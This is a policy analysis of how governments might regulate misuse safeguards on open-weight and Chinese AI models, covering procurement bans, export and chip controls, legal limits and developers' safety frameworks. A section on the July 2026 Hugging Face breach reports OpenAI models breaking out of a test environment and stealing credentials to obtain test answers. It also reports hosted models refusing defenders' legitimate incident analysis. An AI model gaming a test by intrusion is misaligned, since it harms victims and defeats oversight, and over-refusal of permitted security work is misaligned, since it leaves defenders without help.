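Developers that publish their weights are harder to pressure. Airbnb and DoorDash pay Alibaba and the other developers nothing, so the developers would lose little immediate revenue if these companies stopped using their models. A developer might still want to keep such users, because widespread use helps it sell its paid services and newer models. Some recent Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which will give those users more influence.

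Most customers have little reason to ask for misuse safeguards. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, and that service works just as well if someone else uses Qwen to attack a hospital. Airbnb needs a model that is cheap and polite to guests, and one that refuses too many requests would be a nuisance. A government that wants buyers to demand safeguards has to make them care about harm to other people.

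To guard against biological weapons, Section 1654 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from buying or renewing a model that the Secretary had designated as a possible biological risk until the model had been tested and had suitable safeguards. The tests would have to consider whether someone could get dangerous help by fine-tuning the model, which is the main weakness of open weights. The Secretary could waive the rule for urgent security reasons, but only in writing and for a limited time.

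The rule would take effect about two years after the bill passed. If Congress passed it at the end of December 2026, the Pentagon's guidance would be due around the end of June 2027. The condition would apply 18 months after the Pentagon issued that guidance, so around the end of 2028 if the guidance came out on time. By then, developers will probably have published several more generations of models.

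Section 1651 would also give Chinese developers no reason to improve their safeguards, because it would ban their models however safe they were. Suppose better safeguards would cost Moonshot $5 million and readmission to a foreign market would earn it $50 million. Moonshot should pay if the market will reopen once its model passes a test, but if the ban depends on the company's nationality, it would spend the $5 million and still be excluded.

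A government worried about espionage may have good reason for a permanent ban, obviously so at the Pentagon. Hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses could instead accept a model from any country if it passed an independent test that included attempts to remove its safeguards. This conditional rule would put more pressure on developers than a permanent ban.

Such a test would favor safeguards that still work after a model is published, like leaving dangerous biology out of the training data. Refusals alone would not be enough. A developer would have to add these safeguards before training or releasing its next model, and customers would have to want that model enough for the developer to notice losing them.

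## Supply-chain rules, entity listing and export controls

The US government has trade powers that are stronger than the bans on government use. The Commerce Department can forbid American companies from doing business that involves a foreign technology. It can also stop foreign developers from getting American technology, including the chips they use to train models. Neither power lets the government withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

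### Supply-chain rules

In 2019 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information and communications technology from "foreign adversaries", which include China and Russia. The rules under this order, known as ICTS, cover buying, importing, installing and using such technology, and hosting applications for download. Before prohibiting a transaction, the department must find that it poses an unacceptable risk to national security or an undue risk to critical infrastructure.

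The department used this power against a single company in June 2024, when it banned the antivirus software of Kaspersky, a Russian firm. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* explains that Russian law could compel Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, and that antivirus software has deep access to its users' computers. The department considered this an unacceptable risk however well the software worked. The ban stopped sales to new American customers in July and updates at the end of September. Existing users could keep the software without penalty, but it would soon lose its value without updates, whereas a downloaded language model would keep working.

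In January 2025 the department banned a category of technology. From model year 2027, carmakers may not sell passenger cars in the United States that contain certain communication or automated-driving software from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. The rule exempts most open-source software if anyone can study and change its full source code. A similar rule for open-weight models would have to drop this exemption, or the department would have to argue that published weights differ from source code because nobody can read them as a programmer reads code.

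Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, supports such a rule. He told Froman, in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, that the department should bar American businesses from buying access to Chinese models and American cloud companies from hosting them. He would not punish individuals who download a model.

Kimi K3's licence would make part of such a ban easy to apply. It requires any company that sells access to hosted models and earns more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The department could prohibit those agreements. DeepSeek's licence for R1 requires no such agreement, so the department would have to prohibit the hosting itself.

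The department drafted rules against Chinese open-source models in the summer of 2025 and circulated them within the administration, according to Axios. The officials who blocked the order on host liability stopped these rules too. The draft is not public, so it is unclear whether it would have covered private copies as well as hosting.

A supply-chain rule could remove Chinese models from American clouds and probably from Hugging Face. Someone planning an attack might then move to a foreign host that American police would find harder to question.

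### The Entity List

Nobody may send American goods, software or technology to a foreign organisation on the Entity List without a licence, but the list doesn't restrict what Americans receive from these organisations. When the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's software under the supply-chain rules, it also put three Kaspersky companies on the Entity List, though the listing alone would have left the software on sale.

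Axios reported, from a source close to the administration, that the department considered listing several Chinese AI laboratories in 2025, and that this would "effectively cut off" American access to their models without a licence. The experience of Z.ai suggests otherwise. The department listed the company, then called Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Since then:

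- The American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.
- Hugging Face has used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in.
- Z.ai has published the weights of several new models, and anyone in the United States can download them.

Investors haven't abandoned Z.ai. Five U.S. senators wrote in their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that the share price of an "entity-listed Chinese lab", apparently Z.ai, roughly doubled after the US government made Anthropic suspend two models in June. Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 that month, which may have contributed to the rise.

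The listing may still affect how Americans use Z.ai's models. A programmer who pastes a company's unpublished source code into Z.ai's own service could be exporting technology to a listed company. Running a downloaded copy avoids this problem, so a cautious company has a reason to stop using the service that Z.ai can monitor. Some companies may also avoid a listed developer to protect their reputations, which may be what Axios's source meant.

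DeepSeek appears to have avoided a listing so far. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but the administration held off for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. As of October, the government had still not listed any developer of open-weight models over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). A Reuters report of 18 November in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, said officials had "stopped short" of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies.

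Treasury sanctions would go much further, because Americans generally may not pay a sanctioned company, sign contracts with it or provide it with services. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he could sanction Chinese companies that had stolen American intellectual property through distillation. Sanctions would probably end Moonshot's paid business with Americans, but their effect on free downloads would depend on the legal limits described below.

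### Chips and rented computing power

Limits on chips affect a developer's next model. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had used chips in Thailand to build Kimi K3.

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, announced a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips, and it took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply such chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies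 if the customer's ultimate parent is based there, so a Chinese group can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

A US rule requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Data centres already serving these companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excludes many American-owned buyers.

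The threshold for a large amount of computing is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the number of bits it handles in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they perform

760 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 9.6 × 10^24

operations in a year. That is almost exactly the estimate for the first stage of training DeepSeek V4-Pro. Kimi K3 could have taken more than two years at this rate. A developer could rent chips in several data centres, but the rule counts data centres together if they are linked to share work, which training a single large model across them would probably require.

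The limits already seem to matter to developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the companies as saying that Moonshot expects major releases to take a year or more instead of six months if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Better defences against distillation had already slowed it. On 23 November Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it said matched models three or four times as large. Developers can therefore still improve their models with less computing, as they did before the rule.

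Slower releases would help defenders even if safeguards stayed the same. Suppose each new Kimi model is six months behind the best closed models when it comes out. If Moonshot releases one every six months, its newest model is on average nine months behind. If it releases one a year, the average is twelve months. Defenders would gain three months on average, unless another developer published a better model in the meantime.

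### Whether access to chips could depend on safeguards

Access to American computing power is valuable enough that the US government could use it to influence a Chinese developer's safeguards, but it hasn't done so. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the November rule as aiming to stop companies in "countries of concern" from using American chips to train advanced models. Testing its models thoroughly doesn't make it easier for a laboratory to get access.

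A January 2026 rule attaches conditions to some chip licences. The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must check each shipment. The applicant must also list remote users connected with China, Russia and several other countries. BIS could add a condition about misuse to this kind of licence. For example, it could approve rented computing for a Chinese laboratory only if, before publishing each model's weights, the laboratory let outside experts test whether the model could help with biological weapons and hacking.

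A condition on access to computing power would be easier to enforce than a fine, because a developer that broke it would lose that access. The condition would have to cover the decision to publish the model's weights, and might require the developer to keep them private if the model failed.

A US offer of computing power to Chinese developers in exchange for testing their unreleased models could fail for several reasons. The US government would have to help companies it is trying to slow down. Beijing might forbid the companies to let foreign inspectors test the models. A developer with enough Chinese chips, or smuggled American ones, could refuse.

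McGuire wants to restrict running Chinese models as well as training them, and would ban the use of American chips to run them anywhere in the world. He notes that American companies make almost all the chips that can run a model as large as Kimi K3. Such a rule could raise the price of Moonshot's service and discourage large hosts, but it would be hard to enforce against an attacker who rented only the hardware.

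The table compares the four measures.

| Measure | What it restricts | Effect on published weights | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain rule | American companies hosting, buying or using the model | Fewer American hosts, no effect on copies abroad | Loses American business customers |
| Entity List | Sending American goods and technology to the developer | None | Has more trouble getting chips and software |
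| Treasury sanctions | Americans dealing with the developer | Uncertain | Loses American customers and most dollar payments |
| Chip and rental controls | Selling chips to the developer or to data centres that serve it | None | Trains its next model more slowly |

### Legal limits in the United States

Treasury sanctions and the supply-chain rules both rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. An exemption that Congress added to the Act in 1988 and widened in 1994 bars the president from using these powers to restrict the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format and whether or not anyone pays. In 2020 federal judges blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok partly on this ground, in *TikTok v. Trump* and *Marland v. Trump*.

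A company that wanted to keep using Chinese model weights could argue that they are informational materials, because the developer has published the files for anyone to study and copy. The government could reply that people use a model as a tool and don't read it. The Kaspersky ban gives this reply some support, because it treats software as a product the government can prohibit. No court appears to have decided the question for model weights. Congress could avoid the question by passing a new statute, as it did for TikTok in 2024.

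Export controls don't apply to technology and software already published without restrictions on further distribution. They also cover only what leaves the country, whereas American companies would be importing Chinese models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* therefore calls the idea of using export controls against these models "puzzling".

The US government has tried to control model weights directly only once. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* introduced export controls on weights, but only for certain advanced closed models. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks if the government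 applies them at the right points.

Americans could also challenge a ban under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreign organisations abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot itself would have a weaker case than its American users. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

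Whether a ban survived a court challenge would depend largely on the government's reason for it. Courts more readily accept rules about what software does, such as breaking into networks, than rules against the ideas it expresses. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes including a model's agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions among the risks to measure. A ban based on that measurement would be much easier to challenge than one based on the model's hacking ability.

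*Regulate, Don't Ban* suggests that an American developer with a complaint about copying should go to the International Trade Commission, which can block unfair imports. This would not work well for downloads, because a federal appeals court ruled in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015) that the commission's power covers physical articles and not data sent electronically.

### World trade rules

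China could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that a ban discriminates against its companies. WTO agreements on goods and services let a country take measures it "considers necessary" for its essential security in wartime or another international emergency. The US government says only the country taking the measures can judge whether they qualify. WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019 a panel accepted that Russia's conflict with Ukraine justified Russian limits on transit, but in 2022 panels rejected the security argument for American tariffs on steel and aluminium.

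A ruling against the United States would have little practical effect. The WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the US government has blocked the appointment of new members. A country that loses can appeal to the empty body, which leaves the ruling without legal force.

A safety test for every model would be easier to defend than a ban on Chinese ones. WTO rules on services allow measures necessary to protect human life if they don't discriminate arbitrarily. China would also struggle to object in principle, because it requires security assessments of its own.

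### European and British trade tools

The EU controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses, but its controls, like the American ones, exclude information in the public domain. It can also impose sanctions if all member governments agree. In March 2022 it banned companies from distributing the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik, including online, and the EU's General Court upheld the ban on RT's French channel. The EU can therefore order its own companies to stop carrying foreign material, but it did so in response to wartime propaganda, which is very different from publishing a model with weak refusals. A separate sanctions programme covers people responsible for cyberattacks, but it probably wouldn't cover a developer that only published a model an attacker later used.

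In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would let the EU restrict equipment and software from high-risk foreign suppliers in critical sectors. Like the American supply-chain rules, it would protect the organisations that use the technology. The AI Act is better suited to preventing misuse because its duties concern the safety of the model.

Britain has no general equivalent of the American supply-chain rules. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 lets ministers restrict equipment suppliers, and they have used it to order telecoms companies to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The Act does not cover AI models in other businesses. The Procurement Act 2023 lets ministers bar a supplier from public contracts on national security grounds.

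Europe has some influence over chips because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines used to produce the most advanced ones. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell those machines to China. Like the American controls, this restriction does not depend on how safely Chinese developers behave.

### The dispute over banning Chinese models

The release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 revived the idea of a ban. Kratsios accused Moonshot of using restricted chips and of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied the copying. *Regulate, Don't Ban* quotes Nathan Lambert as saying that Fable 5 probably came out too late to have affected K3. McGuire finds the copying accusation credible because K3 often calls itself Claude and writes in a similar style. Both traits could also come from training on Claude's answers on the public internet or on answers from an earlier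 Claude model.

McGuire's main argument for a ban concerns espionage and sabotage. The United States already bars Chinese cars and some other Chinese products on security grounds, and he thinks Chinese models are riskier because they may write the code for everything else. Inspectors can't tell from the weights whether a model will insert flaws into code in particular circumstances. He also worries that American companies won't spend billions on training if others can copy the results. These concerns are serious, but they are separate from the risk that someone will use K3 to plan an attack.

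Two groups of companies opposed restrictions in July. One was represented by the Little Tech Association, a new start-up group, which wrote to President Trump and other officials on behalf of almost 200 companies, including Proton and Y Combinator, asking for continued access to open models from abroad, with targeted safeguards, according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration not to ban* reports their argument that a ban would weaken American start-ups while the models kept spreading elsewhere. One member, Suhail Doshi, said hundreds of companies would collapse immediately. That seems exaggerated, given how quickly DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models, though a small company would struggle more with the higher cost.

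The other letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), defends open-weight models in general and does not mention China. It began with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, and 235 companies had signed by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Press accounts sometimes treat the two letters as one. *Regulate, Don't Ban*, for instance, quotes the start-ups' letter but attributes it to 179 companies and says that OpenAI and Google joined later, although those two signed NVIDIA's letter.

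The industry letter admits that developers lose control of published weights and that altered copies are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in open models. Many signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Hugging Face hosts the models.

Anthropic did not sign the industry letter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight AI and denied trying to protect Anthropic's closed models from competition. Anthropic's statement asked for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei doubts that defenders will always benefit from equal access. He fears that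 a model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The letter has the better argument on hacking, because a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within hours.

Critics doubt Anthropic's motives. *Regulate, Don't Ban* describes Anthropic's position on distillation as an indirect way of removing its main open-source competitors. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, wrote in July that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". OpenAI's decision to sign the industry letter a week later fits poorly with his claim. Anthropic would gain customers if Chinese models disappeared, but its proposed tests would also apply to its own models.

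### Two alternatives to a ban

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* and *Regulate, Don't Ban* both start from safety tests but use the results differently. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes that CAISI test Chinese models quickly and publish the results, which it estimates would cost about $60 million a year. The government would then work with American developers to write standards for trustworthy models, which cloud companies and other buyers would adopt voluntarily at first. The Commerce Department could later use the test results to decide, in a supply-chain rule, which Chinese models to restrict and for which purposes. The article also recommends tighter chip controls to weaken Chinese developers, regardless of how their models perform in the tests.

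*Regulate, Don't Ban* would instead require every capable model, American or Chinese, to pass tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and escape from human control before entering the US market. The government could withdraw a model if later tests found a problem. Ideally, an international agency would do the testing. Unlike a ban based on nationality, this plan would reward a Chinese developer for better safeguards. For open-weight models, the tests would have to come before publication, but a developer with few American customers could skip them and publish from China.

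Tech Policy Press similarly argues that banning open models is a bad idea, but that this doesn't justify exempting them from duties to reduce risk.

By late November the administration had chosen neither a ban nor mandatory tests. Officials were considering whether to make American companies say on their websites which Chinese models they use. The Jerusalem Post describes this as a way to discourage Chinese AI without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb said it relied "overwhelmingly" on American models. Disclosure could help customers who worry about espionage, but they would learn little from it about misuse. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that labels would be meaningless without public test results.

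### Misuse, espionage and competition

Officials often give several reasons for the same measure. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar, the committee's chair, said the November chip rule would keep chips from people with bad intentions and protect "America's lead in the AI race".

One way to separate these aims is to imagine that a company in Texas had published Kimi K3. The worries about Chinese intelligence services and losing business to China would largely disappear, but an attacker could still download the model, remove its refusals and use it against a hospital. McGuire said that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models as such. His own proposal exempts American ones, so it would leave the Texan model available.

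Chip controls do more to prevent misuse, although that is not their main purpose. They can delay when a more capable model becomes available without safeguards, but they cannot improve the safeguards on models that are still released unless the government makes access to chips conditional on those safeguards.

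## How the gap affects developers who are bound

Rules that don't cover every developer can still reduce harm. Some people give up when a safeguard stops them, and those who switch to a model the rules don't cover may get less help from it. The benefit depends on how many people switch and how capable that model is.

### How much misuse moves elsewhere

The harm that remains after safeguards depends on how many blocked attempts move to a model outside the rules and how useful that model is. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose people make 1,000 attempts to misuse models from developers that the rules bind, and each attempt that gets full help causes one unit of harm. Safeguards stop 90% of the attempts, and the other 100 cause 100 units. If half of the 900 blocked attempts move to an outside model that is 40% as useful, they add 450 × 0.4 = 180 units, for a total of 280. If 90% of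 them move to a model that is 90% as useful, they add 810 × 0.9 = 729 units, for a total of 829.

In general, the harm is

H = N × (1 − s × (1 − m × u))

where N is the number of attempts, s is the share that safeguards stop, m is the share of blocked attempts that move, and u is the usefulness of the outside model compared with the covered one. The same safeguards prevent 72% of the harm when few people switch to a poor alternative, but only 17% when most switch to a good one.

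Improving safeguards also prevents less additional harm when blocked users can turn to a good model. If a developer raises the share of misuse attempts it stops from 90% to 95%, it prevents another 40 units of harm when half of the blocked attempts move to the poor model, but fewer than 10 when 90% move to the good one.

Testers have measured parts of s and u, but apparently nobody has measured m. Laboratory tests show how often a safeguard resists a particular technique, not what share of real attempts it stops. After Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, programmers there recovered their output within days. This may mean that skilled people switch quickly, but many of them may have got around the block instead.

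Hacking tests give a rough idea of u. The table applies three results described earlier to the illustrative calculation, assuming that half of the blocked attempts move.

| Result used to estimate usefulness | Outside model | Covered model | u | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in a simulated attack | Kimi K3: 17 | Best American models: 28.5 | 60% | 368 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | Kimi K3: 1 | Best American models: 6 or 7 | 14–17% | 164–175 |
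| Exploits built in 410 attempts | GLM-5.3: 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 | 89% | 502 |

The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. An attack that stops halfway may be worthless to a criminal, so counting steps probably overstates Kimi K3's usefulness.

The calculation also leaves out people who never try a covered model. The attacker in South Korea relied mainly on DeepSeek's model and may have chosen it for its price. Stronger safeguards at OpenAI would not have affected that choice.

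For any given task, the benefit of safeguards shrinks as outside models improve. Once an open-weight model can do the task as well as a covered one, u reaches 100%, and safeguards stop only the people who don't switch. Open-weight models are about four to seven months behind in hacking, so safeguards on a new hacking ability may provide most of their benefit in those first months.

### Clauses tied to rivals' conduct

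A developer whose safeguards achieve less may want to relax them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all allow for this to some extent in their safety policies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, requires safeguards on models that reach a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

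- It must judge that the change does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI introduced it. The condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as outside models improve. In the illustrative calculation, dropping all safeguards would raise the harm from 280 to 1,000 if the alternative is poor, but only from 829 to 1,000 if it is good. It is also easy to be more protective than a developer with no safeguards.

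OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the clause. But rivals' models can also affect its decisions less visibly, because its internal safety group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not apply the three conditions to that judgment.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google considers what other public models can do and how well their developers safeguard them whenever it decides whether the remaining misuse risk is acceptable. Google reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, the marginal risk from releasing its own "is likely low". It lists no special conditions for relying on this argument.

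Anthropic has changed its position the most. Williams and Freund trace the history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the company said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. It later widened this exception to cover any rival about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and turned its most demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry.

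Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Williams and Freund agree that the earlier commitments were conditional, but say Anthropic let people believe they were binding.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now commits the company to maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. If Anthropic judges industry-wide risk to be high but goes ahead partly because other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, its risk report must compare its safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected the decision. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve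 the report.

Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' safety measures for very powerful future models, and to delay its own work if necessary. The promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained. One careless laboratory could therefore release Anthropic from it, but the laboratory would need to be close to the frontier, because the promise concerns models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

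The policy has no capability threshold specifically for hacking, the area in which testers have best documented the progress of outside models. Anthropic still puts safeguards against hacking on its models, but the policy does not commit it to keeping them.

Anthropic's February rewrite is the clearest case of a company changing its promises because of what rivals might do. Williams and Freund point out that it did not weaken any safeguard already in place. They think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would break, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic says the situation it feared has not yet arisen. Its August 2026 risk report assesses both the absolute risk from its models and how much they add to the risk from other companies' models. The blogger thezvi (2026) welcomed this in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

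The law leaves less room for clauses about rivals. OpenAI wrote a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework has no such clause, and it commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. California and New York also prevent a developer from discounting a danger because another AI model already gives the same information. A company can still revise its framework, and it decides what level of risk is acceptable.

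The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) appears to have no equivalent clause either. The nearest provision lets a company skip some steps, such as an independent evaluation, if its own release is comparable in safety to one whose compliance is already established. A rival's poorly guarded model would therefore not count.

### The Hugging Face breach

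Safeguards can also drive away people who are trying to prevent harm, as happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The models got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers. They collected passwords and other credentials and spent a weekend moving through several internal systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first tried leading models through their developers' paid services, but the developers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. Using its own servers also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

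Hugging Face later identified the American models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026).

In *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, Shen (2026) reports that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in an environment it believed was sealed. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and broke in to get them. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) blame OpenAI for running the models with reduced safeguards in an environment it had not isolated properly.

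The case is a poor example of the danger from developers outside the rules, because the attacking models came from a company that EU and California rules clearly cover. The model that helped the victim came from a company largely outside the rules.

It is better evidence of a flaw in safeguards that judge a request by its content. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 requests to explain exploit code, 950 from investigators and 50 from attackers. If its filter cannot tell them apart and blocks every request, the investigators lose access too. Some of the attackers will then switch to an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did.

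Other defenders have had the same problem. SC Media quotes Krell, a security specialist who still uses the older Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly refuse to analyse attack code. Switching to an open-weight model is easy for a company like Hugging Face, which has the servers and staff to run one, but a small hospital might lose several days finding a host for one.

Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to choose and test, before an attack, a model they can run themselves. Neither the EU nor the states told Anthropic to refuse this kind of work, so it can make exceptions for verified security teams without waiting for lawmakers.

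### The June 2026 export directive

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed a much harsher restriction on one company, Anthropic. The company had to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreign citizens living in the United States. Officials were apparently worried about the models' hacking ability.

Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or compensation under their contracts. Officials first let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to selected federal agencies and companies, and Anthropic then restored both models on 1 July.

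The directive was an export control, and better misuse safeguards would not have exempted Anthropic from it. But the directive still shows what can happen when a government restricts one developer while customers can download similar models from others.

There is little evidence that customers moved to Chinese models because of the gap in safeguard rules. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) summarises a CNBC report that names three companies using Chinese models. Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek, while Coinbase and Shopify had adopted models such as Qwen 3 and GLM-5.2. But all three wanted to cut costs and might have switched anyway.

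Figures on how much Anthropic's foreign customers used Chinese models before and after the directive would be stronger evidence, but none appear to be public. Customers could also have switched to an older Claude model or to another American company. OpenAI was a less certain alternative because it had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The longer-term effect may be greater. A customer that has lost access to a model overnight has good reason to keep a downloaded one in reserve, because nobody can switch it off. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend this to smaller countries as part of a wider strategy, though they warn that open-weight models also carry political risk.

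### Whether one-sided rules only handicap the careful

David Sacks, the White House adviser, used the release of Kimi K3 in July to argue against regulation. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports that K3 beat the best American models in blind tests of website coding, at about 40% lower cost. Sacks complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with proposals such as federal approval of new models, and warned that other countries would not follow the same rules.

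One version of the argument should worry people who care mainly about safety. Testing and safeguards cost money and delay releases. If developers that skip them win customers, the careful ones have less money for safety research and less influence over how the technology develops. Anthropic makes the same point, writing that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if it paused alone. Sacks concludes that the United States should regulate less, whereas Anthropic wants regulation that covers every important developer. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed that the government should be able to block models that fail independent safety tests.

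The size of the handicap is uncertain. Writing a safety framework costs far too little to explain Lindy's reported saving of about 95%. California and New York mostly require disclosure, and they exempt low-revenue companies from the heaviest duties. Mandatory approval could be a bigger handicap. If American models are four to seven months ahead in hacking, a one-month wait would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead.

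One reply is that the rules cover the developers with the most capable models. If no outside model can do a dangerous task, a blocked user has no useful alternative, and the safeguards prevent nearly all the harm they are designed to stop. This reply is weaker for older abilities, which outside models may already have. It would also fail if an outside developer took the lead, or if export controls or approval delays held back the covered companies while their rivals caught up.

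Another reply is that regulated companies develop and test practices that others can adopt. Williams and Freund note that 11 companies followed Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks after 2023, and that legislators in California, New York and the EU then drew on those frameworks. DeepSeek's risk policy and Z.ai's delayed release of GLM-5.3 suggest that such practices can also spread to China. Account monitoring and server-side filters transfer less well to developers that publish their weights.

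Delay can also give defenders time. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, it worked with more than 50 partner organisations to find and fix flaws in important software before others could exploit them, according to *Inside Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). By late summer, GLM-5.3 could build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own tests, so the partners had four to five months. That is longer than the 90 days Google's security team normally gives software makers to fix a flaw.

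Anthropic chose to hold the model back, though none of the safeguard laws would have required it to. A legal duty to stage such releases would stop a covered company from cutting the delay short under commercial pressure. But the delay would still end when a developer outside the law's reach published a comparable model, and hospitals that had not installed the fixes by then would remain exposed.
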